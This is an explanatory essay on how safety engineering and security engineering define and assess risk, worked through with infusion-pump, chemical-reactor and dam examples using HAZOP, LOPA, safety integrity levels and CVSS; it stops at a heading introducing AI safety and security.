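# How AI safety and AI security differ from cyber-physical safety and IT security, and where they interact

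## Physical harm, digital harm, and what "safety" and "security" mean

Safety engineers and security engineers both try to prevent loss. Safety engineering developed around machines that can injure people, such as aircraft, trains, reactors and chemical plants, while computer security developed around machines that hold data. The two groups share many terms but often mean different things by them, which causes trouble when a machine can both injure people and hold data.

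An infusion pump and a billing server in the same hospital both have a processor, memory, software and a network connection. The pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets, while the server keeps the accounts and sends out invoices. If the pump's motor sticks or its software drops a decimal point, the patient gets no drug or ten times the dose, and may die. If the billing server breaks down, invoices go out late. If a thief gets into it, the thief can steal names, diagnoses and card numbers, but the theft doesn't physically injure anyone.

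### Two kinds of system, two kinds of harm

The pump is a cyber-physical system, one in which computers sense and control a physical process. The billing server is an IT system, which stores, processes and sends information but has no direct control of a physical process. *SPECTRA 1.0b2 FTF*, from the software standards consortium OMG, defines a "cyber system" as one that processes digital information, and a cyber-physical system as one that also has a feedback loop, in which it reads sensors, drives motors or valves, and reads the sensors again to see what happened. In industry, the computers and networks that run equipment are called operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computers. For example, a refinery's valve controllers are OT, while its payroll system is IT.

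Cyber-physical systems typically cause physical harm, which is injury, death, or damage to property or the natural environment. IT systems typically cause digital harm, which is the loss of secrecy, correctness or availability of data and services, along with the resulting loss of money and privacy. The word "direct" in the definition of an IT system matters because these systems can still cause physical harm indirectly. For example, a patient can be hurt if a records server loses the entry for their allergy and a doctor relies on the incomplete record.

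For a long time, the type of system usually indicated whether it needed a safety or a security specialist. *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* (Kriaa, 2016) recounts that industrial control systems used to be isolated and built from simple parts on proprietary standards. Anyone who wanted to tamper with one generally had to get into the plant. The main concerns were therefore breakdowns, mistakes and weather, which safety engineers knew how to handle. Office computers, by contrast, held information that many people might want, but they didn't control machinery. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević also describe safety and security engineering developing separately, while malfunction was the main concern in safety-critical systems.

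Then companies connected the machines to networks, largely to supervise them more easily and cut costs. Kriaa's examples include trains that receive commands by radio, building controls with internet access, and hydroelectric plants that staff can run from a distance. On offshore oil and gas installations, outside vendors want remote access even to the safety instrumented systems, the separate controllers that shut a process down when measurements leave safe limits. Once a stranger can reach a valve in a cyber-physical system through a network, the valve needs both a safety engineer and a security engineer, and they have to agree on what "safety" and "security" mean.

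### Three places to draw the line

One way to separate safety from security is by the direction of harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) follows work on critical systems such as flight control in using "safety" for the harm a system may do to its environment and "security" for the harm the environment may do to the system. The paper adds that AI researchers use "safety" for a much wider range of harms. Under the critical-systems definitions, a pump that overdoses a patient is a safety problem, and an intruder who gets into the pump is a security problem. The distinction is easy to apply if everyone agrees where the system ends. For example, a nurse's typing error is a fault of the system if the system is the whole ward, but it comes from the environment if the system is only the pump.

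Many engineers instead distinguish the two by cause, assigning accidents to safety and malice to security. Kriaa does this, but adds in a footnote that she offers no absolute definitions and only wants one word per concept. In *Security and safety*, a post on the blog of a tool for checking C programs, Cuoq (2012) explains why the cause matters so much. In safety, he writes, "you are working against a harsh but neutral universe". Enough mediocre detectors used together will catch nearly everything that arrives by chance, but they are less reliable against a smuggler, who can study how they work.

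The French article *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010) sorts faults into three groups. The first is physical accidents, such as manufacturing defects, component failures and bursts of radiation. The second is human faults without intent to harm, whether accidental or deliberate, including software bugs and operator errors. The third is human faults with intent to harm, and only this group involves security. An operator who deliberately silences an alarm because it keeps going off and the shift is nearly over has therefore caused a safety problem, since the operator didn't intend harm.

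The remaining distinction assigns physical harm to safety and digital harm to security. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, makes a similar distinction. One of its risk areas, functional safety, covers accidental bodily injury or property damage from a malfunction. A separate area covers falsified data that lets someone manipulate or disable the application. Functional safety also separates accidental harm from deliberate harm, since the injury has to be both physical and accidental. An injury that an attacker causes by falsifying data therefore falls under the area about data.

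Such mixing is common and easy to miss. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accident or losses and security as freedom from adversarial failures, which seems to distinguish them by cause. A few sentences later, it switches to distinguishing them by kind of harm, treating the loss of personal information as having no direct safety element, whether or not an adversary caused it. Yet an accidental leak of medical records would surely be a safety failure under the paper's own definition, since it is both an accident and a loss.

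### The SEMA framework

In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) try to make these hidden differences visible. They reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security", then tried their framework on the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks. Placing each sector's definitions on one map exposed inconsistencies and overlaps, and they argue that finding these early in a design saves time and leaves fewer risks unaddressed. Engineers can keep their own vocabulary and use SEMA as a grid to show what they mean by "security".

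The letters stand for System, Environment, Malicious and Accidental. The framework classifies harm by direction and cause. A system can harm its environment, be harmed by it, or harm itself, and each kind of harm can be malicious or accidental, which gives six combinations. In the table, "surroundings" means what the framework calls the environment, including people, and the words in brackets are the framework's names for the six kinds of protection.

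| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system | The system harms itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By accident** | A worn infusion pump overdoses a patient (containment ability) | A storm floods a data centre (robustness) | A server's disk wears out and loses its files (reliability) |
| **By malice** | A saboteur makes a factory press crush its operator's hand (safeguards) | A thief copies records from a billing server (defence) | A billing clerk with a grudge deletes the accounts (self-protection) |

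The pump is a safety matter whether classified by direction, cause or kind of harm, and the thief is a security matter by all three criteria. The criteria give conflicting classifications for the flood and the saboteur. Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction by direction does not cover the last column, where no harm crosses the system's boundary.

A flood that ruins a server room is a security problem if we classify it by direction, because the water comes from outside the system, but a safety problem if we classify it by cause, because no one intended it. The kind of harm depends on who is affected. Customers lose access to their data, which is digital harm, while the owner loses servers, which is property damage and therefore physical harm. In practice, security teams often do the planning for floods. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security as preserving the confidentiality,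 integrity and availability of information, and that definition does not require an attacker.

The classifications reverse in the saboteur case. The press harms the person standing next to it, so this is safety by direction, and a crushed hand is physical harm, so it is also safety by the third line. It is security only by cause. Suppose the factory's safety team considers only accidents and its security team considers only damage to the company's own systems and data. Both teams could do their work perfectly, and neither would consider the crushed hand. Leaving the words vague does the most damage in this case, which is called a safety harm from a security violation, meaning harm to people or surroundings whose causal chain includes an attack or unauthorized access.

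Even summaries of SEMA differ over this cell. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) reports that, under SEMA, security risks are malicious, come from the environment and affect the system. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) reports that security covers malicious attacks on both the system and the environment. The saboteur's press is therefore a security matter in Li and Hankin's summary, but fits neither category in Karanikas's. The flood fits neither category in either summary, because both describe safety as dealing with accidents that harm the environment.

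Karanikas also objects to the framework itself. One objection is that attackers can be inside a system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. Karanikas describes the framework as a simple choice between system and environment, but it also has a column for systems that harm themselves, which can include such insiders. Another objection is that a safety disaster can begin and end outside the system, as in 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and the plant contaminated the surrounding area. This objection is easy to overstate, though, because it mostly shows that a real accident has several steps and that a single arrow describes only one of them.

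Kort and Rudina (2016) classify an attack by its whole path, which avoids having to choose between its origin and the kind of harm it does. They split a system's surroundings into an informational part (I) and a physical part (P), with the system (S) in between. The first letter of a path gives the origin and the last gives the kind of harm. An attack that steals data from the system or stops it working is I-S. One that goes through the system to reach other people's computers is I-S-I. Their example is cross-site scripting, in which a badly built website passes an attacker's code on to its visitors. An I-S-P attack goes through the system into the physical world. Their examples are Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and an attack on a German steel mill.

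Karanikas prefers to distinguish safety from security by whether someone intended the outcome, not merely the action. This handles the case of the operator with the silenced alarm. He acknowledges that it fits official practice less well, since the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 crashed the aircraft deliberately and investigators still treated it as a safety event.

Direction is probably the best of the three distinctions for defining the terms, because the cause is often unknown until long after the event, and the kind of harm can change partway through. Safety then means keeping a system from harming the people and things around it, and security means protecting the system from them, especially from attackers. Who started the event and whether it led to lost data or physical injury should be described with separate terms.

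### Hazard, threat and risk

Safety engineers organise their work around hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, such as air in the pump's tube or a motor running when it should have stopped. The condition has to belong to the system. For an aircraft, the hazard is flying too close to a mountain, which designers and pilots can do something about, rather than the mountain itself.

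Security engineers organise their work around threats. A threat is an event that could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. It is usually a deliberate act, such as a criminal using a stolen password, but natural events such as floods also count. A threat normally needs a vulnerability to cause damage. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, such as a server that requires only a password to log in.

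Both fields use the concept of risk, which is distinct from a hazard or a threat. ISO 31004, the international guidance that Kriaa cites, treats risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and its consequences, and advises against calling the event or the hazard itself a "risk". Air in the pump's tube is a hazard however often it occurs; the risk depends on how often it occurs and how badly it hurts the patient. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from *intolerable* risk, so a safe pump can still, very rarely, kill someone. The two fields differ on how to put a number on "very rarely", because the record of past attackers, unlike that of past breakdowns, is not a decent guide to the future.

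The two vocabularies can describe the same event. Suppose the pump runs ten times too fast because of a false flow reading, which could come from a worn sensor or an attacker. The hazard is the same in both cases, and a mechanical limiter that prevents such a flow is a good remedy for both. Some engineers conclude that intent hardly matters for design, which is reasonable for a mechanical limiter. The argument is weaker if the limiter is software on the same network, because an attacker could switch it off before forging the reading.

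### When one word covers both

Kriaa notes that German and Spanish each use one word for both safety and security (*Sicherheit* and *seguridad*), and Spiekermann adds that Portuguese and Swedish do too. English has two words, but the Wikipedia definitions Spiekermann quotes both amount to protection from harm. In French, Kriaa's abstract uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, while the 2010 French article on critical systems borrows the English words "safety" and "security" and uses *sécurité globale* for the two together.

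The fullest complaint about this vocabulary concerns Chinese. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (English title "Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), points out that engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, so terms that relate the two no longer distinguish them. For example, "security-informed safety", which means safety assessment that counts attacks among the causes of hazards, becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word already used for guards and diplomatic protection, for security. Laws and existing standards would keep their official names.

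Zhao illustrates the problem with an imagined review of a self-driving car. The developers argue that they have a remedy for every hazardous scenario they identified. That argument would fail if an attacker got past the signature check on software updates and installed one that changes how the car perceives the road. But if the paperwork labels every problem *anquan*, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards was complete, and never ask for a threat model or proof that the signature check works. Zhao has no count of real reviews that went wrong in this way, but the scenario is plausible, and an English-speaking reviewer who uses "safety" loosely could make the same mistake.

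### Four ways the two can be related

Zhao separates the words "safety" and "security" so that engineers can study how the two affect each other. Kriaa, following earlier work by Piètre-Cambacédès, lists four possibilities: one depends on the other, they reinforce each other, they conflict, or they are independent.

Li and Hankin use a hypothetical pipeline to define precisely how safety can depend on security. Two sensors measure the pressure. A pump moves the fluid, a valve can block it, and each has its own remote terminal that takes commands from a control centre. If a sensor gives an abnormal reading, both pump and valve must switch off. In their worked example, one of the formal conditions for the pipeline to count as safe is a security condition, that an attacker has not jammed any of the three connections among the control centre and the two terminals. If an attacker jams one, the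 running pipeline no longer meets the conditions for safety, even though the pump is working exactly as before.

Kriaa illustrates reinforcement with the way machines check their messages. A common safety measure is the cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation, and a mismatch shows that noise on the line has corrupted something. The check does not stop an attacker, who can alter the message and recompute the number. A message authentication code works similarly but needs a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a matching code. It also detects noise, so one mechanism can serve both safety and security.

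A stock example of conflict between safety and security is the exit door of a building with restricted access. The fire officer and the guard both have valid concerns, but one wants the door unlocked so that people can escape and the other wants it locked to keep intruders out.

Li and Hankin also try to measure which of these relations holds. They calculate a state's safety degree by counting the "safe" conditions it meets and subtracting the "unsafe" ones, and they calculate its security degree the same way. A change to the system is reinforcing if one degree rises and the other does not fall, and conflicting if one rises while the other falls. This is a simple way to make engineers check both safety and security before they install anything. The degrees themselves are less reliable because every condition has equal weight, whether it concerns a burst pipe or a minor setting.

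*Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, a 2020 survey of 68 methods, omits independence and names only the other three relations. Kriaa includes it because engineers save effort when they know that two measures do not affect each other. For example, a metal guard over a conveyor belt neither strengthens nor weakens the encryption on a billing server, so the people in charge of each can work without coordinating.

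## How safety and security are assessed, and why they are assessed separately

Engineers mostly assess safety and security separately, even though a measure taken for safety can strengthen or weaken security. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) describes normal industrial practice as two independent risk assessments, one for the physical plant and one for its computers.

A hypothetical chemical reactor shows how the two assessments differ. The reactor is a closed steel vessel in which a reaction gives off heat. If too much material flows in, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts, which may kill anyone nearby. Four safeguards are meant to prevent this. A control loop, made up of a pressure sensor, a controller and a feed valve, keeps the pressure steady. An alarm with its own sensor alerts an operator, who can stop the feed by hand. A safety instrumented system, with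 its own sensor and controller, shuts off the feed when the pressure passes a limit. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure pushes hard enough against it.

### The safety assessment

Safety engineers begin by identifying a system's hazards, a step called hazard analysis. In chemical plants they commonly use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant part by part and combines each important quantity with a fixed list of guide words, such as NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE. For the reactor, the team would take "MORE pressure" and work out what could raise the pressure, what would happen next and what already protects against it. The fixed list keeps engineers from examining only the failures they already had in mind. Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower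 Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, applied HAZOP to the gate that releases water from a dam and found 18 deviations. For example, combining REVERSE with the control command showed that a wiring error could make the gate open when it should close.

Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the hardest and most failure-prone steps in building a critical system. They know of accidents in modern aircraft caused by flawed safety requirements, but none caused by engineers failing to implement those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

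Next, the team needs to know how rare a burst has to be. The risk can't be reduced to zero, so regulators work with the idea of tolerable risk. In Britain the idea goes back to Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, which recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE notes that this use of "tolerable" was new at the time. It later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

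HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sorts the risks of major industrial accidents into three regions. A company must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, it must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If the risk is broadly acceptable, the company can rely on up-to-date standards and good practice.

According to *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020), a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for the worker at greatest risk, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These figures cover everything at work that could kill that person, so a single event, such as a burst, needs its own target. Companies typically choose a target between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. Beedle thinks many pick the strictest figure because they confuse the two kinds of limit, and then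 buy equipment they can't justify. If the reactor's owner chose a target of 1 burst in 100,000 years, 10,000 such reactors would have about one burst a decade between them.

The target determines how much protection the reactor needs. Engineers describe each protective function by what it must do and how reliably. IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical and electronic equipment, gives an example in an overview of its functional safety standard, IEC 61508: a valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it must make ruptures 150 times less frequent.

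When a safety function rarely has to act, engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. A PFD of 0.005 means the function fails on average once in 200 demands, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 200. IEC 61508 groups PFDs into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
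|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Engineers can measure a PFD directly for only some failures. Random failures happen when parts wear out, corrode or crack. Their timing is unpredictable, but the rate across thousands of similar parts is fairly steady. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same piece of memory at the same time. Replacing the computer with an identical one won't help, because the new one will run the same program.

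Software therefore has no wear rate to look up. Khlaaf explains that developers instead apply more rigorous methods as the required SIL rises, on the view that more careful work leaves fewer mistakes. According to IEC, SILs exist because systematic failures are important. It cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which nearly two-thirds of the primary causes arose before the equipment entered service (44% in specification and 21% in design, installation or commissioning).

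With these pieces, the safety engineer can estimate how often the reactor will burst. The figures below are invented for the example.

| What goes wrong | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| The control loop lets the pressure rise | 0.1 times a year |
| The operator misses the alarm | 0.1 per demand |
| The safety instrumented system fails (SIL 2) | 0.005 per demand |
| The relief valve fails to open | 0.01 per demand |

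The vessel bursts only if all four fail, so the engineer multiplies: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005. That is 5 bursts in 10 million years, which is 20 times lower than the target of 1 in 100,000, so the reactor passes. The process industry calls this kind of calculation a layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. A full LOPA would also add the frequency of bursts from other causes of high pressure, such as a loss of cooling, and compare the total with the target.

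The figures are invented but close to the ones engineers use. Beedle has the same values for a control loop and a relief valve, and HSE gives 0.1 as typical for an operator who has to act on demand. Some are conventions more than measurements. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the safety standard, engineers who count an ordinary control system as the cause of an accident can't claim that it fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year (Health and Safety Laboratory, 2016). Beedle points out that a site with 200 control loops would then have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks, which doesn't match what plant staff tell him. For accidents of this kind, the calculation probably overestimates the risk.

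The estimate also depends on the alarm having its own sensor. In Beedle's own example, the alarm for a high liquid level comes from the same loop that controls the level, so he gives the alarm no credit when that loop fails. If the reactor's alarm shared a sensor with its control loop, the estimate would rise tenfold to 5 in a million, which still meets the target but by a much smaller margin.

### The security assessment

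A security engineer assessing the same reactor starts with what an attacker might want to reach. Tantawy and colleagues take their steps from guidance by NIST, the US standards institute: identify the assets, find their vulnerabilities, map the possible attacks, test them, and decide which risks are unacceptable.

The reactor's assets include its controllers, the laptop engineers use to program them, the network and the product recipe. For each, the engineer considers confidentiality, integrity and availability. A competitor who copies the recipe breaks confidentiality. Someone who changes a pressure reading breaks integrity, and someone who crashes the controller breaks availability. In an office, a stolen file might well be the main worry. Tantawy and colleagues argue that an intruder who reaches a plant's control network is probably after the physical process, since most of the valuable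 information is already available on the company's office network.

The engineer then considers who might attack and how they could get in, a process known as threat modelling. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts attackers of spacecraft into seven tiers, from "script kiddies", who use other people's tools without much skill, through hired hackers and insiders, to the most capable states. Analysts judge how motivated and capable the attackers are and how difficult the attack is, then score its likelihood from 1 to 5. The paper calls this analysis subjective, and the scores are based on the analysts' judgment of the attackers rather than a count of past attacks.

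Engineers often map the routes an attacker could take by drawing an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it branching out below. Tantawy and colleagues drew one for the controller of a reactor simulated on real industrial control equipment at Qatar University. In one branch, the attacker falsifies the controller's outputs, which requires knowing how the controller is wired, having the software or the skill to program it, and gaining privileged access, perhaps by guessing a password. In another, the attacker crashes the controller through its built-in web server. The team assigned each step a probability and calculated that a direct attack on the controller had about a 3.3% chance of succeeding.

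Suppose the engineer finds a flaw in the web server of the invented reactor's controller. The engineer can compare it with other flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the system. The base score reflects the flaw itself, including how hard it is to exploit and what an attacker could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Threat metrics adjust the score for what attackers are currently doing. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, environmental metrics adjust it for the site, including any protections already in place and how important the affected machine is.

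FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", though many people read it as a measure of danger. A score of 9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of attack, or three times the chance of a flaw that scores 3. The base score is the same whether the controller runs a reactor or a garden fountain. According to FIRST's specification, if the threat and environmental metrics are left blank, the calculation assumes the highest severity for them. CVSS also scores one flaw at a time, so neither score would show that two flaws with modest scores may together open a route from the office network to the safety controller. Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective and don't model threats at the level of the whole design.

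Penetration testers try to break in as a real attacker would, and they can combine small flaws. Their work also gives engineers a better idea of how much effort each step of an attack takes. A successful break-in is strong evidence that the system is insecure, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers couldn't break in within the time they had. Testing also isn't always practical. Few plant managers would allow it on a running reactor, and Tantawy and colleagues had to leave out the test for their safety system because the system had been designed but not built.

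The security engineer produces a ranked list of weaknesses and attack routes. The owner can use it to decide what to fix first, but it includes no rate comparable to the safety engineer's 5 bursts in 10 million years.

### An attacker who defeats three layers at once

Now suppose an attacker gets into the plant's network, uses the control loop to open the feed, silences the alarm and stops the safety controller from shutting anything off. (Attackers have broken into a safety controller at a real plant.) Only the relief valve is left. HSE's *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* describes such devices as mechanical and self-acting, so there is nothing in the valve to hack.

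Suppose this attack succeeds once in 1,000 years. The valve fails 1 time in 100, so attacks burst the vessel 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. Successful attacks are 100 times rarer than control faults in this example, yet they cause 20 times as many bursts. Attacks and accidents together burst the vessel 0.0000105 times a year, so the reactor now misses its target.

The earlier multiplication went wrong because it assumed that the layers fail independently. If a worn sensor makes the control loop fail, the operator is no more likely than usual to miss the alarm, so 0.1 × 0.1 is a fair estimate. But the intruder who takes over the control loop silences the alarm in the same attack. Given that attack, the alarm and the safety controller each fail with probability 1, however reliable they are against wear.

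A real plant can have this weakness even if its designers have kept the layers apart. Tantawy and colleagues note that IEC 61511 strongly recommends separate sensors, computers, valves and power supplies for the control and safety systems. Many plants still connect the two with a data link so that they can exchange readings. An attacker can take over the control system first and then use the link, which the safety system trusts. Let *a* be the chance that a direct attack on the control system succeeds, *s* the same for the safety system, *x* the chance of getting from the control system into the safety system, and *y* the chance of getting in the other direction. The chance that the attacker controls both is

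*as* + *a*(1 − *s*)*x* + (1 − *a*)*sy*.

In the worked example, a plant's control and safety systems share only a cable. An attacker can compromise both by attacking each directly, or by compromising one and moving to the other. The example sets the probability of a successful direct attack at 0.033 for the control system (*a*) and 0.003 for the safety system (*s*). The probability of moving from control to safety (*x*) is 0.0426, and from safety to control (*y*) 0.2813. Together, these values give a probability of about 0.0023 that both systems are compromised. Treating the two compromises as independent and multiplying their overall probabilities gives about 0.00015, which understates the risk by a factor of about 15.

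Frempong-Kore and colleagues found the same problem at their dam gate. An attacker could feed the controller a false low water level while suppressing the alarms. The controller would keep the gate shut, the operator would have no reason to step in, and the water would rise. The ordinary HAZOP already included both deviations, each with its own safeguards. The researchers also point out that a second water-level sensor, a standard safeguard, doesn't help if both sensors send their readings over the same network.

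Safety engineers know that layers can fail together. HSE's guidance on control systems tells them to look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, and to use different technologies, such as relief valves, for different layers. An attacker is harder to guard against than a power cut because an attacker can search for the one thing that all the layers share. Even the 0.01 for the relief valve may be too optimistic, since designers size the valve for the situations they foresee, and an attacker who controls the feed might create a worse one.

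### The missing attack rate

The verdict depends on the figure of one successful attack in 1,000 years. Unlike the other numbers, which come from conventions or failure records, this figure is made up.

| Successful attacks | Bursts a year, all causes | Target of 0.00001 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 years | 0.0001005 | Missed by a factor of 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.0000105 | Just missed |
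| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.0000015 | Met |

The reactor passes if attackers succeed less often than about once every 1,050 years, but nobody could distinguish that rate from once every 1,000 years, or probably even from once every 100.

To estimate the rate for insiders, Tantawy and colleagues suggest starting from the number of employees who can reach each part of the network and the hours they work. The rate for attackers on the internet is much harder to estimate, since their number depends on how well known the company is and on whether its country is currently a target, which can change within weeks. The probabilities in the team's attack tree are similarly hard to estimate. The team based them on its own penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and acknowledges that there are no agreed figures like those for component failures.

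They also tested the effect of changing the assumed chance of a direct attack on the safety system by just 0.001. The risk reduction that the system had to provide changed by about 15% where the chances of attack were small, and by about 80% close to the limit of what was feasible. An error that small could therefore lead an engineer to buy the wrong safety system.

Chemali (2021), in *Méthodologie orientée sûreté de fonctionnement pour la cybersécurité des systèmes de contrôle-commande*, considers the likelihood of an attack impractical to use and sometimes meaningless. He proposes replacing it with a vulnerability score for industrial systems, so that engineers can keep using safety methods that expect a likelihood. The score would help a team rank its weaknesses. But it measures how exposed and serious a flaw is, not a yearly frequency, so engineers can't use it to check whether a system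 meets a target of 1 burst in 100,000 years.

The lack of a measured attack rate makes the total less certain, but it doesn't justify leaving attacks out. That would assume a rate of zero, which is surely wrong for a plant on a network. Even without a measured rate, the owner can use the table to see how rare successful attacks would have to be for the reactor to pass. If the owner isolates the safety controller from the network, its PFD of 0.005 applies again, and the reactor passes at every rate in the table.

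### Averages and worst cases

Attackers also adapt, so their past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do next. This gives engineers a reason to use different methods for security than for safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) points out that a fault that occurs by chance once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it.

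A safety engineer tries to minimise the average loss, weighting each event by how often it happens, while a security engineer tries to minimise the largest loss an attacker could cause by choosing the event. Adding a second pressure sensor on the same network greatly reduces the average loss, because two sensors rarely break at once, but it may not reduce the largest loss at all, because an intruder on that network can falsify both.

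*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) takes the idea further by replacing the probability of an attack with its possibility. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes are added, with a total of 1 across all outcomes, whereas the possibility that at least one of several outcomes happens is the largest of their individual possibilities. If two routes into the reactor's network each have a possibility of 0.3, the possibility that at least one works is still 0.3. "No attack happens" always has a possibility of 1, however likely an attack may be. This avoids false precision about what attackers will do, but the result can't be used in the reactor calculation, because its target is a rate.

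Safety engineers also use worst cases, which narrows the difference between the fields. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the nuclear industry's "design basis", the worst conditions that a plant has to withstand, and the rule in civil aviation that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Engineers apply that rule no matter how rare the fault is. Some probabilities in safety also depend on more than counting failures. The probability of failure on demand assigned to a safety controller depends partly on trust in how carefully its developers worked.

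Security engineers can't plan for an unlimited worst case. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) treats an attacker with complete knowledge of the system as the worst case. If that attacker also has unlimited time, money and helpers inside the plant, no defence will hold. Someone therefore has to decide which attackers the reactor should withstand, and that decision nearly always depends on which ones they think are likely to attack. The fact that attackers adapt justifies a separate method for estimating attacks, but it doesn't justify keeping the results separate, since an engineer can include a worst-case attack in the safety calculation, as in the reactor example.

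### Frozen designs and urgent patches

Safety engineers tend to avoid changing an approved design because their evidence covers that design in a particular setting, and any change can undermine that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Engineers must therefore revisit at least part of the safety argument for each new version of the software.

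Security engineers want to install updates quickly, because attackers also learn about a flaw once it becomes public. Qi and colleagues list regular patching as a basic part of running a secure system. The reactor's safety engineer may want months to check a new version of the controller's software, while the security engineer wants it installed this week.

Changing a system after commissioning can cause harm, but freezing its design keeps any faults it already has. In the HSE study of 34 incidents, changes made after commissioning were the primary cause in 20%, or about seven cases. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike also crashed computers around the world in 2024. But the HSE study doesn't count the changes that went well or the accidents that changes prevented, and it found that most faults were there from the start.

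IEC 61508 allows modifications if engineers reassess what the change affects, so the conflict over patching is mostly about speed. Neither the safety engineer nor the security engineer can alone compare the risk of installing a patch too early with the risk of leaving a known flaw open. Because patching calls for the two to talk more often, it is a poor reason to assess the reactor's safety and security separately.

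### Sharing failures and hiding weaknesses

Safety improves when people share their failures. If a relief valve sticks in one plant, the operators of every other plant with the same valve should be told, and telling them won't make the valve fail any sooner. But a report that a reactor's safety controller accepts a default password could help someone break in.

Qi and colleagues describe how the distinction between safety and security affected US policy on nuclear weapons. Officials often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because information about nuclear security could reveal weaknesses in the United States' own systems. This made it useful to specify exactly which techniques counted as safety and which as security.

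Secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the details of an unfixed weakness, but a less convincing reason to assess safety and security separately. Security engineers publish a great deal, and CVSS would have little purpose if nobody told anyone else about vulnerabilities. Safety documents can be sensitive too. The reactor's HAZOP is roughly a list of ways to burst the vessel and the safeguards against each one. An attacker would find it very useful, so a security engineer should probably decide where to keep it. The safety engineer can also do the reactor calculation without knowing the password, and only needs to know that one intruder could disable three layers.

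### Two professions

The remaining reason safety and security are assessed separately is historical. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, when it dealt mainly with communications. He writes that people have long known that a security flaw can endanger safety, but the two disciplines have not become well integrated. Khlaaf says that this separation also causes problems when outsiders borrow a technique, because they miss limits that its usual practitioners take for granted.

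Governments and funders have also treated safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues report that nuclear negotiators and treaties dealt with the two separately, so the rules on sharing information and the legal frameworks also developed apart. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from working together more. In AI research, the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while a different programme, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, funded work on defending AI against attacks.

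Someone who knows how relief valves corrode probably doesn't also know how to break into a controller, so the reactor needs two specialists, but they could still work on one assessment. Assessing safety and security separately has also left gaps. US rules already required makers of medical devices to manage safety risks. According to Qi and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

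## What AI safety and AI security mean, and how they differ from the older fields

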